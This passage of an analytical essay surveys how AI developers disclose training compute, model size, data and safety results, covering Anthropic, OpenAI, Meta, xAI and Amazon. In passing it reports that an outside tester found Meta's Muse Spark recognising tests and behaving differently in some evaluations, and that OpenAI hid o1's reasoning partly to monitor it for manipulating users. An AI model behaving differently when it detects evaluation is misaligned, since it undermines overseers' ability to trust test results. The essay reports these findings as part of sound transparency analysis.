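The index could start rising faster for at least two reasons. Suppose it rises 5 points each time Anthropic quadruples its training compute. If Anthropic quadruples compute every year, the index will rise 5 points a year. If it starts quadrupling compute every six months, the index will rise 10 points a year, even if its researchers work no faster. But the index would also rise 10 points a year if compute kept growing at the old rate and Claude helped the researchers find improvements worth another 5 points a year.

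The difference matters because one of Anthropic's risk thresholds depends on whether AI doubles the pace of its research. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not believe its use of Mythos 5.2 had done so. Zvi disagreed, citing a central estimate of 1.88 times with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. He also cited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times for a newer internal model. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

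Because outsiders don't know each model's training compute, they can't tell how much of the faster progress came from larger training runs and have to rely on Anthropic's judgement or METR's.

Some problems with the cards would remain even if Anthropic published parameter counts and compute figures. Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. Zvi agreed, but complained that he couldn't tell what score would have changed the decision. Anthropic could fix that by stating the score in advance, without telling rivals anything about how it trains its models.

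### From safety to competition

Anthropic gave commercial reasons for withholding details about Claude 4. They appear in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers the model item by item for the Transparency Index. The Index team prepared the report (Stanford CRFM, 2025), but several entries use "we" to mean Anthropic, and the team's comments attribute the reasons to the company.

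The report has 34 items on the data, computing and other resources behind Claude 4. Anthropic withholds all or part of the information for 23 of them because it is proprietary and "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". These 23 include the number of training tokens, the training compute, the chips, the cost, and the energy and water used. A later entry gives the same reason for withholding the parameter count and architecture. None of the 34 items mentions the wish to avoid speeding up AI progress, which was Anthropic's only stated reason in 2023.

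This is the reverse of the shift Sutskever predicted for OpenAI. Anthropic may still hold its earlier view, since the two reasons don't conflict. But by 2025 it had become one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history, and it had more to lose from helping a rival.

The two reasons appeared together in the June 2026 system card. According to an extract that a reader posted on the forum Hacker News under *System Card*, Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less helpful to people trying to build competing models, for instance when they asked about large-scale training systems or chip design. Users would not be able to tell when this happened. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that enforcing the ban would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic had long left this kind of knowledge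 out of its publications and was now trying to keep the model from sharing it too.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers publish many evaluations but often not enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Secrecy about how a model was built therefore also makes the long sections on what it can do less reliable.

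Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 software flaws that other people had already published. Readers can't interpret that score without knowing whether the training data included descriptions of the flaws. Evidence from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is easier to trust on this point because the model can't have memorised bugs that nobody had found. One of Mozilla's engineers said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox, where earlier Claude models had already helped to remove the easier bugs.

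In its closest thing to a reply, Anthropic argued that naming the sources of its licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible", according to the Stanford report. That is true of a bare list of publishers, which would reveal little about safety or whether the training data included test questions. But Anthropic could report how much the training data overlaps with each test without naming its sources, as OpenAI did for many of the tests in the GPT-4 report.

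## OpenAI's own reports after GPT-4

OpenAI left the same details out of its reports on the next models after GPT-4, and in 2024 it began to hide part of its models' output. It later made two large exceptions. In August 2025 it described the design of two open-weight models in detail, and in November 2026 it published a record of how well its base models (models before post-training) predict text.

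### GPT-4o

GPT-4o takes in text, audio, images and video, and replies in text, audio or images. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) discloses that a single neural network handles all of these.

The section on data and training has no parameter count, token count, chip type or compute figure. OpenAI did not repeat its 2023 statement that it was withholding details, and it gave no reason for leaving them out. Google had also dropped its explanation between PaLM 2 and Gemini.

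The GPT-4o system card describes training data at greater length than the GPT-4 paper, which mentioned only public and licensed data. For GPT-4o, OpenAI listed web pages, code, mathematics, images, audio and video, and gave a cut-off of October 2023 for text and voice. It said that the public data came mostly from standard machine learning datasets and web crawls, and that partners had given it access to paywalled content, archives and metadata. It named one partner, the stock-photo company Shutterstock, but described the partnership as being for "building and delivering AI-generated images", so readers can't be sure that Shutterstock's pictures were used to train GPT-4o. The card gives no quantities or shares for any source.

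OpenAI also said it used classifiers to filter out hateful and violent material and information that could help someone make weapons. It used digital fingerprints to find and delete images whose owners had opted out of training. Artists who opted out know what OpenAI says it did, but they have no way to check it.

OpenAI says most of its effective safety work happens after pre-training, because filters can't deal with harms that depend on context. That is reasonable for a chemistry question, which may be innocent or dangerous depending on who asks. If OpenAI is right, readers would learn less about a model's safety from a full description of its data than Schmidt had hoped in 2023. They could still use the description to find gaps, such as languages or subjects that the data hardly covers.

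### Hidden reasoning in o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Before answering, these models write a chain of thought, in which they break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try other approaches. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2024), *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, a reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. o1 kept improving with more compute for this training and more time to think about each question. OpenAI gave no figures for the training compute or thinking time in that account.

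This was more useful to other developers than the GPT-4 paper's one sentence on post-training, because it showed them what kind of training was worth trying. o1's reinforcement learning also made the missing compute figure harder to estimate, because the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token covers the text-prediction phase and outsiders had no similar rule for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought. ChatGPT users saw a summary of it, while API customers paid for the reasoning tokens but could not read them. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of these tokens for a request that needed a lot of reasoning, so a customer could pay for many thousands of words and see only a paragraph.

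OpenAI gave a safety argument for hiding the model's reasoning. It wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating the user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning to follow its content rules. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things OpenAI doesn't want users to see, so it hid them. OpenAI also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". Willison took the latter to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train their models on the reasoning.

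The safety and competitive reasons for withholding the reasoning text are stronger than they were for GPT-4's parameter count. A rival could train directly on the reasoning text, whereas knowing a parameter count would only save it some experiments. The safety reason is also specific, and readers can follow each step. But it only explains why OpenAI didn't show the raw text to ordinary users. OpenAI could have let outside researchers read it under an agreement without changing how it trained the model.

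Willison, who builds software on such models, called the decision "a big step backwards" because developers could no longer see how a model had handled a complex prompt. Researchers had a similar problem. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) could use the number of o1's reasoning tokens but not their text. Such counts can show that the model worked longer on one problem than on another, but not whether it reasoned correctly or guessed.

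OpenAI relaxed this policy in February 2025, when it began to show more of the reasoning of a newer model, o3-mini, according to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), an article in TechCrunch. Until then, users had seen only summaries, which were sometimes wrong. OpenAI was probably responding to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released R1, a similar model that showed its full reasoning. If so, competition, earlier one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding information, was now pushing it to show more.

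### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said there would be no separate card because the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Yet OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. A month later, it added the model to ChatGPT for paying subscribers.

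Nobody outside OpenAI could check how it decided which models counted as frontier models. Google had similarly explained why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card yet by calling the model "experimental". Two groups, one led by the researcher Owain Evans and one at the start-up SplxAI, soon found evidence that GPT-4.1 might be less well aligned than GPT-4o. A developer can't know in advance that a model needs no safety report just because the company has a more capable one.

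OpenAI published the *o3 and o4-mini system card* for its next reasoning models. The card's section on data and training first says that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason, which readers had known since o1.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it a "unified system" that decides when to reply quickly and when to think longer. A single parameter count may no longer be enough to describe such a product, because different requests can take very different amounts of computation.

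Training compute still mattered, though, because people were arguing in 2025 about whether larger training runs were still worthwhile. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than its predecessor, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, thought that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of the year. OpenAI needed many of those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

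If this is right, OpenAI held back from larger training runs because chips were scarce and it had found ways to improve its models with less compute, and larger runs might still have worked. Many headlines were less hopeful about scaling. OpenAI could have settled much of the argument by publishing one number for each model.

### The gpt-oss models

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two text-only reasoning models that anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains the fullest description of an OpenAI language model since the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI called it a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around the models.

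Both models are mixtures of experts. The larger has 36 layers, each 2,880 units wide, with 128 experts per layer. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts in a layer and picks the top four, so the model uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters at a time. The smaller model has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters per token. As in GPT-3, the attention layers alternate between a full pattern and a narrower one, which here covers 128 tokens.

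Readers can check the size of the larger model against its design. If each expert consists of three square grids of numbers, each as wide as the model, the experts contain:

36 layers × 128 experts × 3 × 2,880² ≈ 114.7 billion parameters

OpenAI gives 114.71 billion for this part of the model. Attention and the vocabulary account for the other 2.1 billion.

OpenAI could not have released the weights without revealing the models' size, as with Google's open-weight Gemma models, and users need the architecture to run the models. The table separates what the weights would have revealed from what OpenAI chose to add.

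| Item | What the gpt-oss card contains | Would the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, width, experts, attention pattern, vocabulary of 201,088 tokens | Yes, together with the code that runs the model |
| Size | 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters | Yes |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 chips; number not given | No |
| Training compute | 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger model, almost ten times fewer for the smaller | No |
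| Dataset construction | "Trillions of tokens" of text, mainly science, coding and general knowledge; a filter for dangerous biology; cut-off June 2024 | No, though testers could estimate the cut-off |
| Training method | Text prediction, then reinforcement learning similar to o3's | Not in any detail |

The most useful voluntary disclosure is the number of chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in a number format that developers commonly use for training. At full utilisation, 2.1 million chip-hours come to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the usual 30% to 50%, the total is between 2.2 × 10^24 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly a tenth to a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

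Dividing this range by 6 × 5.13 billion active parameters gives 73 trillion to 121 trillion training tokens. That looks wrong, since it is at least five times the figure that circulated for GPT-4. The chips may have run well below their usual utilisation, or some of the hours may have gone into reinforcement learning. OpenAI listed the hours under pre-training but didn't say what the "training run" included. The compute estimate could therefore be too high, and readers still don't know the token count.

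OpenAI disclosed least about the training data. For GPT-3 it had published five sources, the share of each and a total of 300 billion tokens. The gpt-oss model card says "trillions of tokens", which could mean 3 trillion or 90 trillion, and lists no sources. It also omits the number of problems used in reinforcement learning. A well-funded laboratory could copy the design of gpt-oss exactly and still end up with a different model. OpenAI didn't explain the omission. Competition and copyright are both plausible reasons, as they were in 2023.

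Judging by how OpenAI assessed the release, safety is a less plausible reason for withholding data. The company worried that attackers could fine-tune the weights to remove the models' refusals, and that it could not withdraw the models afterwards. So it trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Its internal advisory group concluded that these versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already came close to their results.

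The release also makes the continued secrecy about GPT-4 harder to justify on safety grounds. At its longest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023. The scores come from different prompting methods, but the newer model is clearly capable. OpenAI released the whole model, contrary to Sutskever's forecast about open-sourcing, while still withholding GPT-4's parameter count.

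OpenAI also left the full chain of thought visible in gpt-oss. It had little choice, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer can read every token it produces. Rivals could therefore train on the reasoning of these models, which came close to o4-mini on many tests. They still could not train on the raw reasoning of OpenAI's best models.

### The record of pre-training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published numbers about its closed models too. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts the loss of OpenAI's base models over time, starting with GPT-3.5. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*).

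The chart plots log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss in the GPT-4 report. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token in a test text, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

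Some of the values come from Pachocki's post, and others from a reply by Anthropic, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column is a general ability score that Anthropic calculates from many tests.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
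| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | |

The chart shows the same loss for GPT-4o and o1 to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model or a very similar one. If so, nearly all of o1's advantage came from post-training. Readers can infer this without relying on o1's own documents.

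The post identifies the models in its 2026 chart but gives no compute figures, absolute or relative. OpenAI's 2023 chart, which also used internal code, showed each model's relative compute without identifying the smaller models.

A reader can't fill this gap by combining the two charts. Pachocki referred to OpenAI's "current main evaluation dataset", so the sample of code may have changed since 2023. Even if it hasn't, the 2023 curve describes models trained with GPT-4's methods, so a later model with a lower loss may have used more compute, better methods or both.

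For the GPT-4 report, OpenAI estimated the lowest possible loss by fitting a curve. In the 2026 post, however, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI doesn't know how predictable the code really is. The lowest possible loss depends on that predictability, and it affects how impressive an improvement is. Going from 0.80 to 0.75 covers a sixth of the remaining distance if the minimum is 0.50, but half if it is 0.70.

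Pachocki's reasons for publishing are almost the reverse of the GPT-4 report's reasons for withholding details. He conceded that the numbers give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. For this measurement at least, safety was the reason to publish, although Sutskever had expected it to become the main reason for secrecy.

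Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Such limits work only if other companies publish these measurements as well.

Microsoft quickly compared its own model with OpenAI's. It had permission to use OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported a loss of 0.819 for the base model of MAI-2, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol (thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Companies without access to OpenAI's code can't make this comparison or check OpenAI's figures.

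Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, objected mainly that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. In the table, o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but was more capable, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. The same objection applies to the chart as a disclosure, because it covers only the first phase of training, and much of the progress since 2024 came from the second.

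IT之家 reports that Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took much less. This is only an upper limit, but it is an absolute figure, which neither the 2023 chart nor the 2026 post gives.

### What METR could calculate

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published an analysis of the numbers, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain plotted loss against release date for the 13 models in the record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. They left out a further model that OpenAI uses only internally. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

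The fall of about 0.15 in loss between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems in mathematics would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, and would take slightly less than one at the later rate. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law like the one in the GPT-4 report predicts that the loss will instead fall by less each year.

Progress along the earlier line was uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, two years later. Zvi noted that loss had still hardly changed by GPT-5.2, and concluded that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. He dated the new improvement in pre-training to GPT-5.3 and called the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

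Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact of OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Zvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 900 with the new one. A loss of 0.91 per token with the old tokenizer adds up to 910 for the whole file, while a loss of 0.904 with the new one adds up to 814. The model would be about 10% better at predicting the file, but its loss per token would barely change. Suleyman suggested measuring loss per byte of text in future, which avoids the problem. However, a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain a break in 2026.

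The more important dispute is about what caused the acceleration. If AI systems were already finding better ways to train their successors, the acceleration might continue and even reinforce itself. In a footnote to his post, Pachocki attributed it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He added that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

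gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that public information explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. After fixing its problems, OpenAI could apply the accumulated ideas and the chips it had gained in the meantime in a few quick steps. gw thought METR should have included this explanation in its report.

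This explanation fits the timing and agrees with Pachocki's footnote, so it is the best one at present, but gw didn't claim to have proved it.

Compute figures would do much to settle the matter. With the training compute of each model, METR could have plotted loss against compute, as OpenAI did in 2023. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, that would mean OpenAI had only used more compute. If they lay well below it, that would mean the methods had improved, and the next question would be how much of the improvement was due to AI.

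OpenAI published some evidence on that question in the same month. *Research acceleration* estimated that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. The report named data, human labour and compute as other inputs to OpenAI's research, but focused on coding agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI doesn't give the cost of its training runs, but it released this figure because it wants the law to require developers to report how far AI is speeding up their research.

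### The plan to register predictions

In 2023 OpenAI planned to register predictions of its models' capabilities before it began large training runs. The closest thing in Pachocki's post is a forecast that further "transformative capabilities" will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wrote that he didn't know what they would be and that OpenAI might not be testing for them yet.

Pachocki's forecast is much vaguer than OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts for GPT-4, which could be proved wrong, as the one for the easiest problems was. It is hard to see what result would disprove Pachocki's, since almost any impressive new ability could be called transformative.

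In his examples from the past, he matched fluent conversation to a loss of 0.99 and productive step-by-step reasoning to 0.91 only after seeing the models do these things, and he acknowledged that nobody could have been sure of it beforehand. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put it more strongly in a comment that Zvi quotes: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

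OpenAI may have registered predictions for later models internally, since it never promised to publish them. Outsiders would gain little from that, because they could not tell a successful forecast from an explanation made up afterwards. Public predictions would also help with the limits that Pachocki proposed. Developers asked to stop at a loss of 0.70 will want to know what to expect there, and so far OpenAI can tell them only that whatever happens will probably be important.

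## Reports from Meta, xAI and Amazon

Google stopped publishing the size of its main models within two months of the GPT-4 report. Meta kept publishing the size of its models for about two more years, and its 2024 paper on Llama 3 is more detailed than the GPT-3 paper on most points. In April 2026, Meta released a model without giving its size, number of training tokens or training compute.

### The Llama 3 paper

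*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes three language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta released the weights of all three. The table lists the details the paper gives about the largest model.

| Item | What the Llama 3 paper contains |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Dense transformer; 126 layers, each 16,384 units wide; vocabulary of 128,000 tokens |
| Size | 405 billion parameters |
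| Hardware | Up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips; their network, storage and failures |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Dataset construction | 15.6 trillion tokens; filters; shares by subject; no list of sources |
| Training method | Optimiser settings, tokens per step, three stages of text prediction, six rounds of post-training |

The numbers are consistent, since 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

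Meta also showed how it chose the model's size. It trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best size for each amount of compute, and fitted a formula for the best number of training tokens, D, given the compute, C:

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta extended its scaling formula to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and got 16.55 trillion tokens and 402 billion parameters, close to what it used. The published constants give only about 10.5 trillion tokens. An exponent of 0.538 would give Meta's figure, so Meta probably cut the exponent to two decimals for publication. At this scale, a difference of 0.008 in the exponent changes the answer by about 60%. Readers can find this discrepancy only because Meta, unlike OpenAI, gave its compute in FLOP.

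The hardware section reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpected. The chips and their memory caused 268 of the unexpected ones. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to step in significantly only three times. Training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day because the midday heat affected the chips.

With all 16,384 chips in use, each performed about 400 trillion operations a second, or 41% of its peak speed. At that rate, the whole run would take 67 days, or about 75 if the chips did useful work 90% of the time, the lowest share Meta reported.

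Meta ran six rounds of post-training. In each round, annotators compared pairs of replies, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. The latest version of Llama then wrote 10 to 30 replies to each prompt, and Meta trained the next version to imitate the reply that the reward model scored highest. Finally, Meta used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reinforcement learning step. Meta had also tried PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for GPT-4, but found that it needed more compute for large models and worked less well, a result that could save a rival months. Meta's table gives the share of comparisons on each subject (82% were general English) but not the total number.

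One of Meta's experiments helps interpret GPT-4's score on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark whose practice questions OpenAI had added to the training data. When Meta added such questions near the end of training, the score of its smallest model rose by 24%, but its largest model hardly improved. The questions may therefore have added little to GPT-4's 92.0%, although GPT-4 was a different model and was trained on them at a different stage. Meta left the practice questions of common benchmarks out of the final stage of training for the models it released.

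Meta withheld the sources of Llama 3's training data but gave the mixture by subject: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Unlike GPT-3's table, which listed sources, this breakdown doesn't show how much of the text came from books or newspapers. Meta described its filters in detail, including one that deleted any line appearing more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, but it did not identify the websites or collections it had filtered.

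Competition is a poor explanation for this gap, since Meta had given its rivals the filters, the proportions and the finished model. Copyright seems more likely, though Meta gives no reason in the paper's section on data.

### From Llama to Muse

In June 2024, a month before the Llama 3 paper, Meta wrote in *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) that collaboration with the global AI community was "more important than ever". It released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 with a launch post and a model card instead of a long paper. The card still included the main figures. Maverick, the larger of the two models released, has 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens. These figures imply roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

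People soon accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions. An executive who has since left the company replied that this was "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could not settle the dispute by examining the open weights, because only Meta could search the training data.

On April 8, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, but withheld its weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

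The only compute figure in the coverage of the launch was relative. Fortune reported Meta's claim that its new methods could match Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Judging by Maverick's model card, that means less than about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below GPT-3's total. The claim is about how efficiently Meta could now rebuild an old model, so it doesn't show how much compute Meta used for Muse Spark.

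Twenty days after the launch, Meta published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Its table of contents lists sections past page 150 but no chapter on the model's architecture, size, compute or data. The report does contain unwelcome findings. Before adding safeguards, Meta judged that the model probably posed a high risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta then checked 20 evaluations and found signs in three that this had affected the model's behaviour.

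Meta described the report as the evidence behind its decision to launch, so the company must have had most of the results by April 8. That makes the delay hard to excuse. Users of the "Contemplating" mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, waited longer for a safety report. Meta announced the mode at the April launch and published a separate report on it on June 3, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*.

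### Meta's reasons

Journalists mostly gave a commercial explanation for the move to closed models. La Nación's *Mark Zuckerberg pide a EE.UU. abrir el juego de la IA* (2026) reports that Meta changed course after falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it began selling access to Muse Spark in July. Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* reports that Meta had started to favour proprietary models it could charge for.

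Meta then partly reversed course. On August 10 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model it had distilled from Muse, and Zuckerberg published the essay that Griffin and Wagner summarise. He argued that control of advanced AI should not be concentrated in a few companies or governments. He also defended distilling other developers' models, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*).

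This is an argument for open weights, and Meta can accept it without publishing anything about training. Outsiders can observe a model's replies but not its training data. Glimmer's model card, which Hugging Face's *Optime 30B* reproduces, describes the data in one sentence: public data, third-party data and information from Meta's own products, with some work by outside vendors and staff.

On October 15 Meta released a larger open model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), the model is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and it uses 8 of the 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Meta's post gives no token count, compute figure or description of the data. Meta promised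 a full evaluation report "soon".

Readers therefore know that training took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, but not how many tokens Meta used. Training would have taken about a tenth of Llama 3's compute with the same number of tokens as Llama 3, and slightly more than Llama 3's compute with ten times as many.

The licence also requires a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model through an API (Financial Express, *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*).

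Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder, remains closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said Meta generally keeps its most advanced models closed for security and performance reasons. Like Sutskever's answer in 2023, this explains closed weights, but not why Meta left out the token count of a model that anyone can download.

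### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, the year he sued OpenAI. Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters that uses two of its eight experts for each token. xAI published the code to run it, but not the training data, the number of training tokens or the amount of compute used.

xAI disclosed less about later models. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The deeplearning.ai article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives a size of 1.7 trillion parameters, but lists the details of the architecture, the training methods, the datasets and the knowledge cut-off as undisclosed. A model card did appear later. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, refers to it.

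xAI was unusually open about one thing, the system prompts, which are the standing instructions that Grok receives before a user's message. It published them so that users could see what the company was asking Grok to do. Then, in July 2025, Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies. xAI's explanation blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison (2025) noticed that this line was missing from the prompts xAI had published. Users who had relied on the published version had been reading an incomplete record, and had no way to know it.

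xAI's cards have also changed purpose. The November 2025 card and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) are about safety tests, but in the Grok 4.5 card, also from 2026, xAI wrote that the main purpose was to describe the model's capabilities. Google's documents had moved the other way, towards safety. In the newer cards, xAI does name one source of training data, anonymised records of programmers' work in Cursor, an AI coding tool. In August 2026, the news site Forkast complained that xAI's latest model still had no formal card, and that Grok 4.5 had lacked one too. xAI's website has cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, so either they came out late or Forkast overlooked them.

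### Amazon

Amazon has never released the weights of its main Nova models, which it sells through its cloud service. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) is subtitled "Technical Report and Model Card", but it is closer to a model card. Amazon compared the models' accuracy, speed and cost and described its safety work, but did not give their parameter counts, number of training tokens or training compute. Amazon later published reports on Nova Premier (2025), its most capable model at the time, and on the Nova 2 family that December.

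In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon described its data in terms that almost any large developer could have used. It listed licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available material, and said it had acquired the data by licensing, web crawling, generating text with AI and paying people to write or label it.

### What predicts disclosure

The table compares the main models in this section with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

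| Model | Weights | Size | Tokens and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Open | Published | Published |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | Open | Published | Tokens published; compute can be calculated |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Closed | Not published | Not published |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Open | Published | Not in the launch post |
| Grok-1 (2024) | Open | Published | Not published |
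| Grok 4 (2025) | Closed | Reported by a news site | Not published |
| Nova (2024) | Closed | Not published | Not published |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Open | Published | Published |

Releasing a model's weights reveals its size and architecture, but does not reliably indicate whether the developer will publish other details. Muse Spark 1.2 is the best test of this because Meta first sold access to it and then released the weights of almost the same model. The release disclosed the parameter count, but the launch post still did not give the number of training tokens or the amount of compute.

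Company size explains very little about how much a company discloses. Meta and Amazon are both among the largest companies in the world, yet in 2024 Meta published nearly everything on the list and Amazon published almost nothing. Meta was no smaller two years later, when it disclosed less about Muse Spark.

Commercial position better explains how much a company disclosed, at least for Meta. In 2024 Meta made its money from advertising and gave Llama away, so a rival that copied its methods would not have taken paying customers from it. Meta became more secretive as it prepared to sell access to its models. Amazon sold access to Nova from the start.

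xAI fits this explanation less well. According to Forkast, it gets more than 95% of its revenue from renting out chips, including to Google and Anthropic. If that is right, xAI has little income from Grok to protect, though it may be hoping for more.

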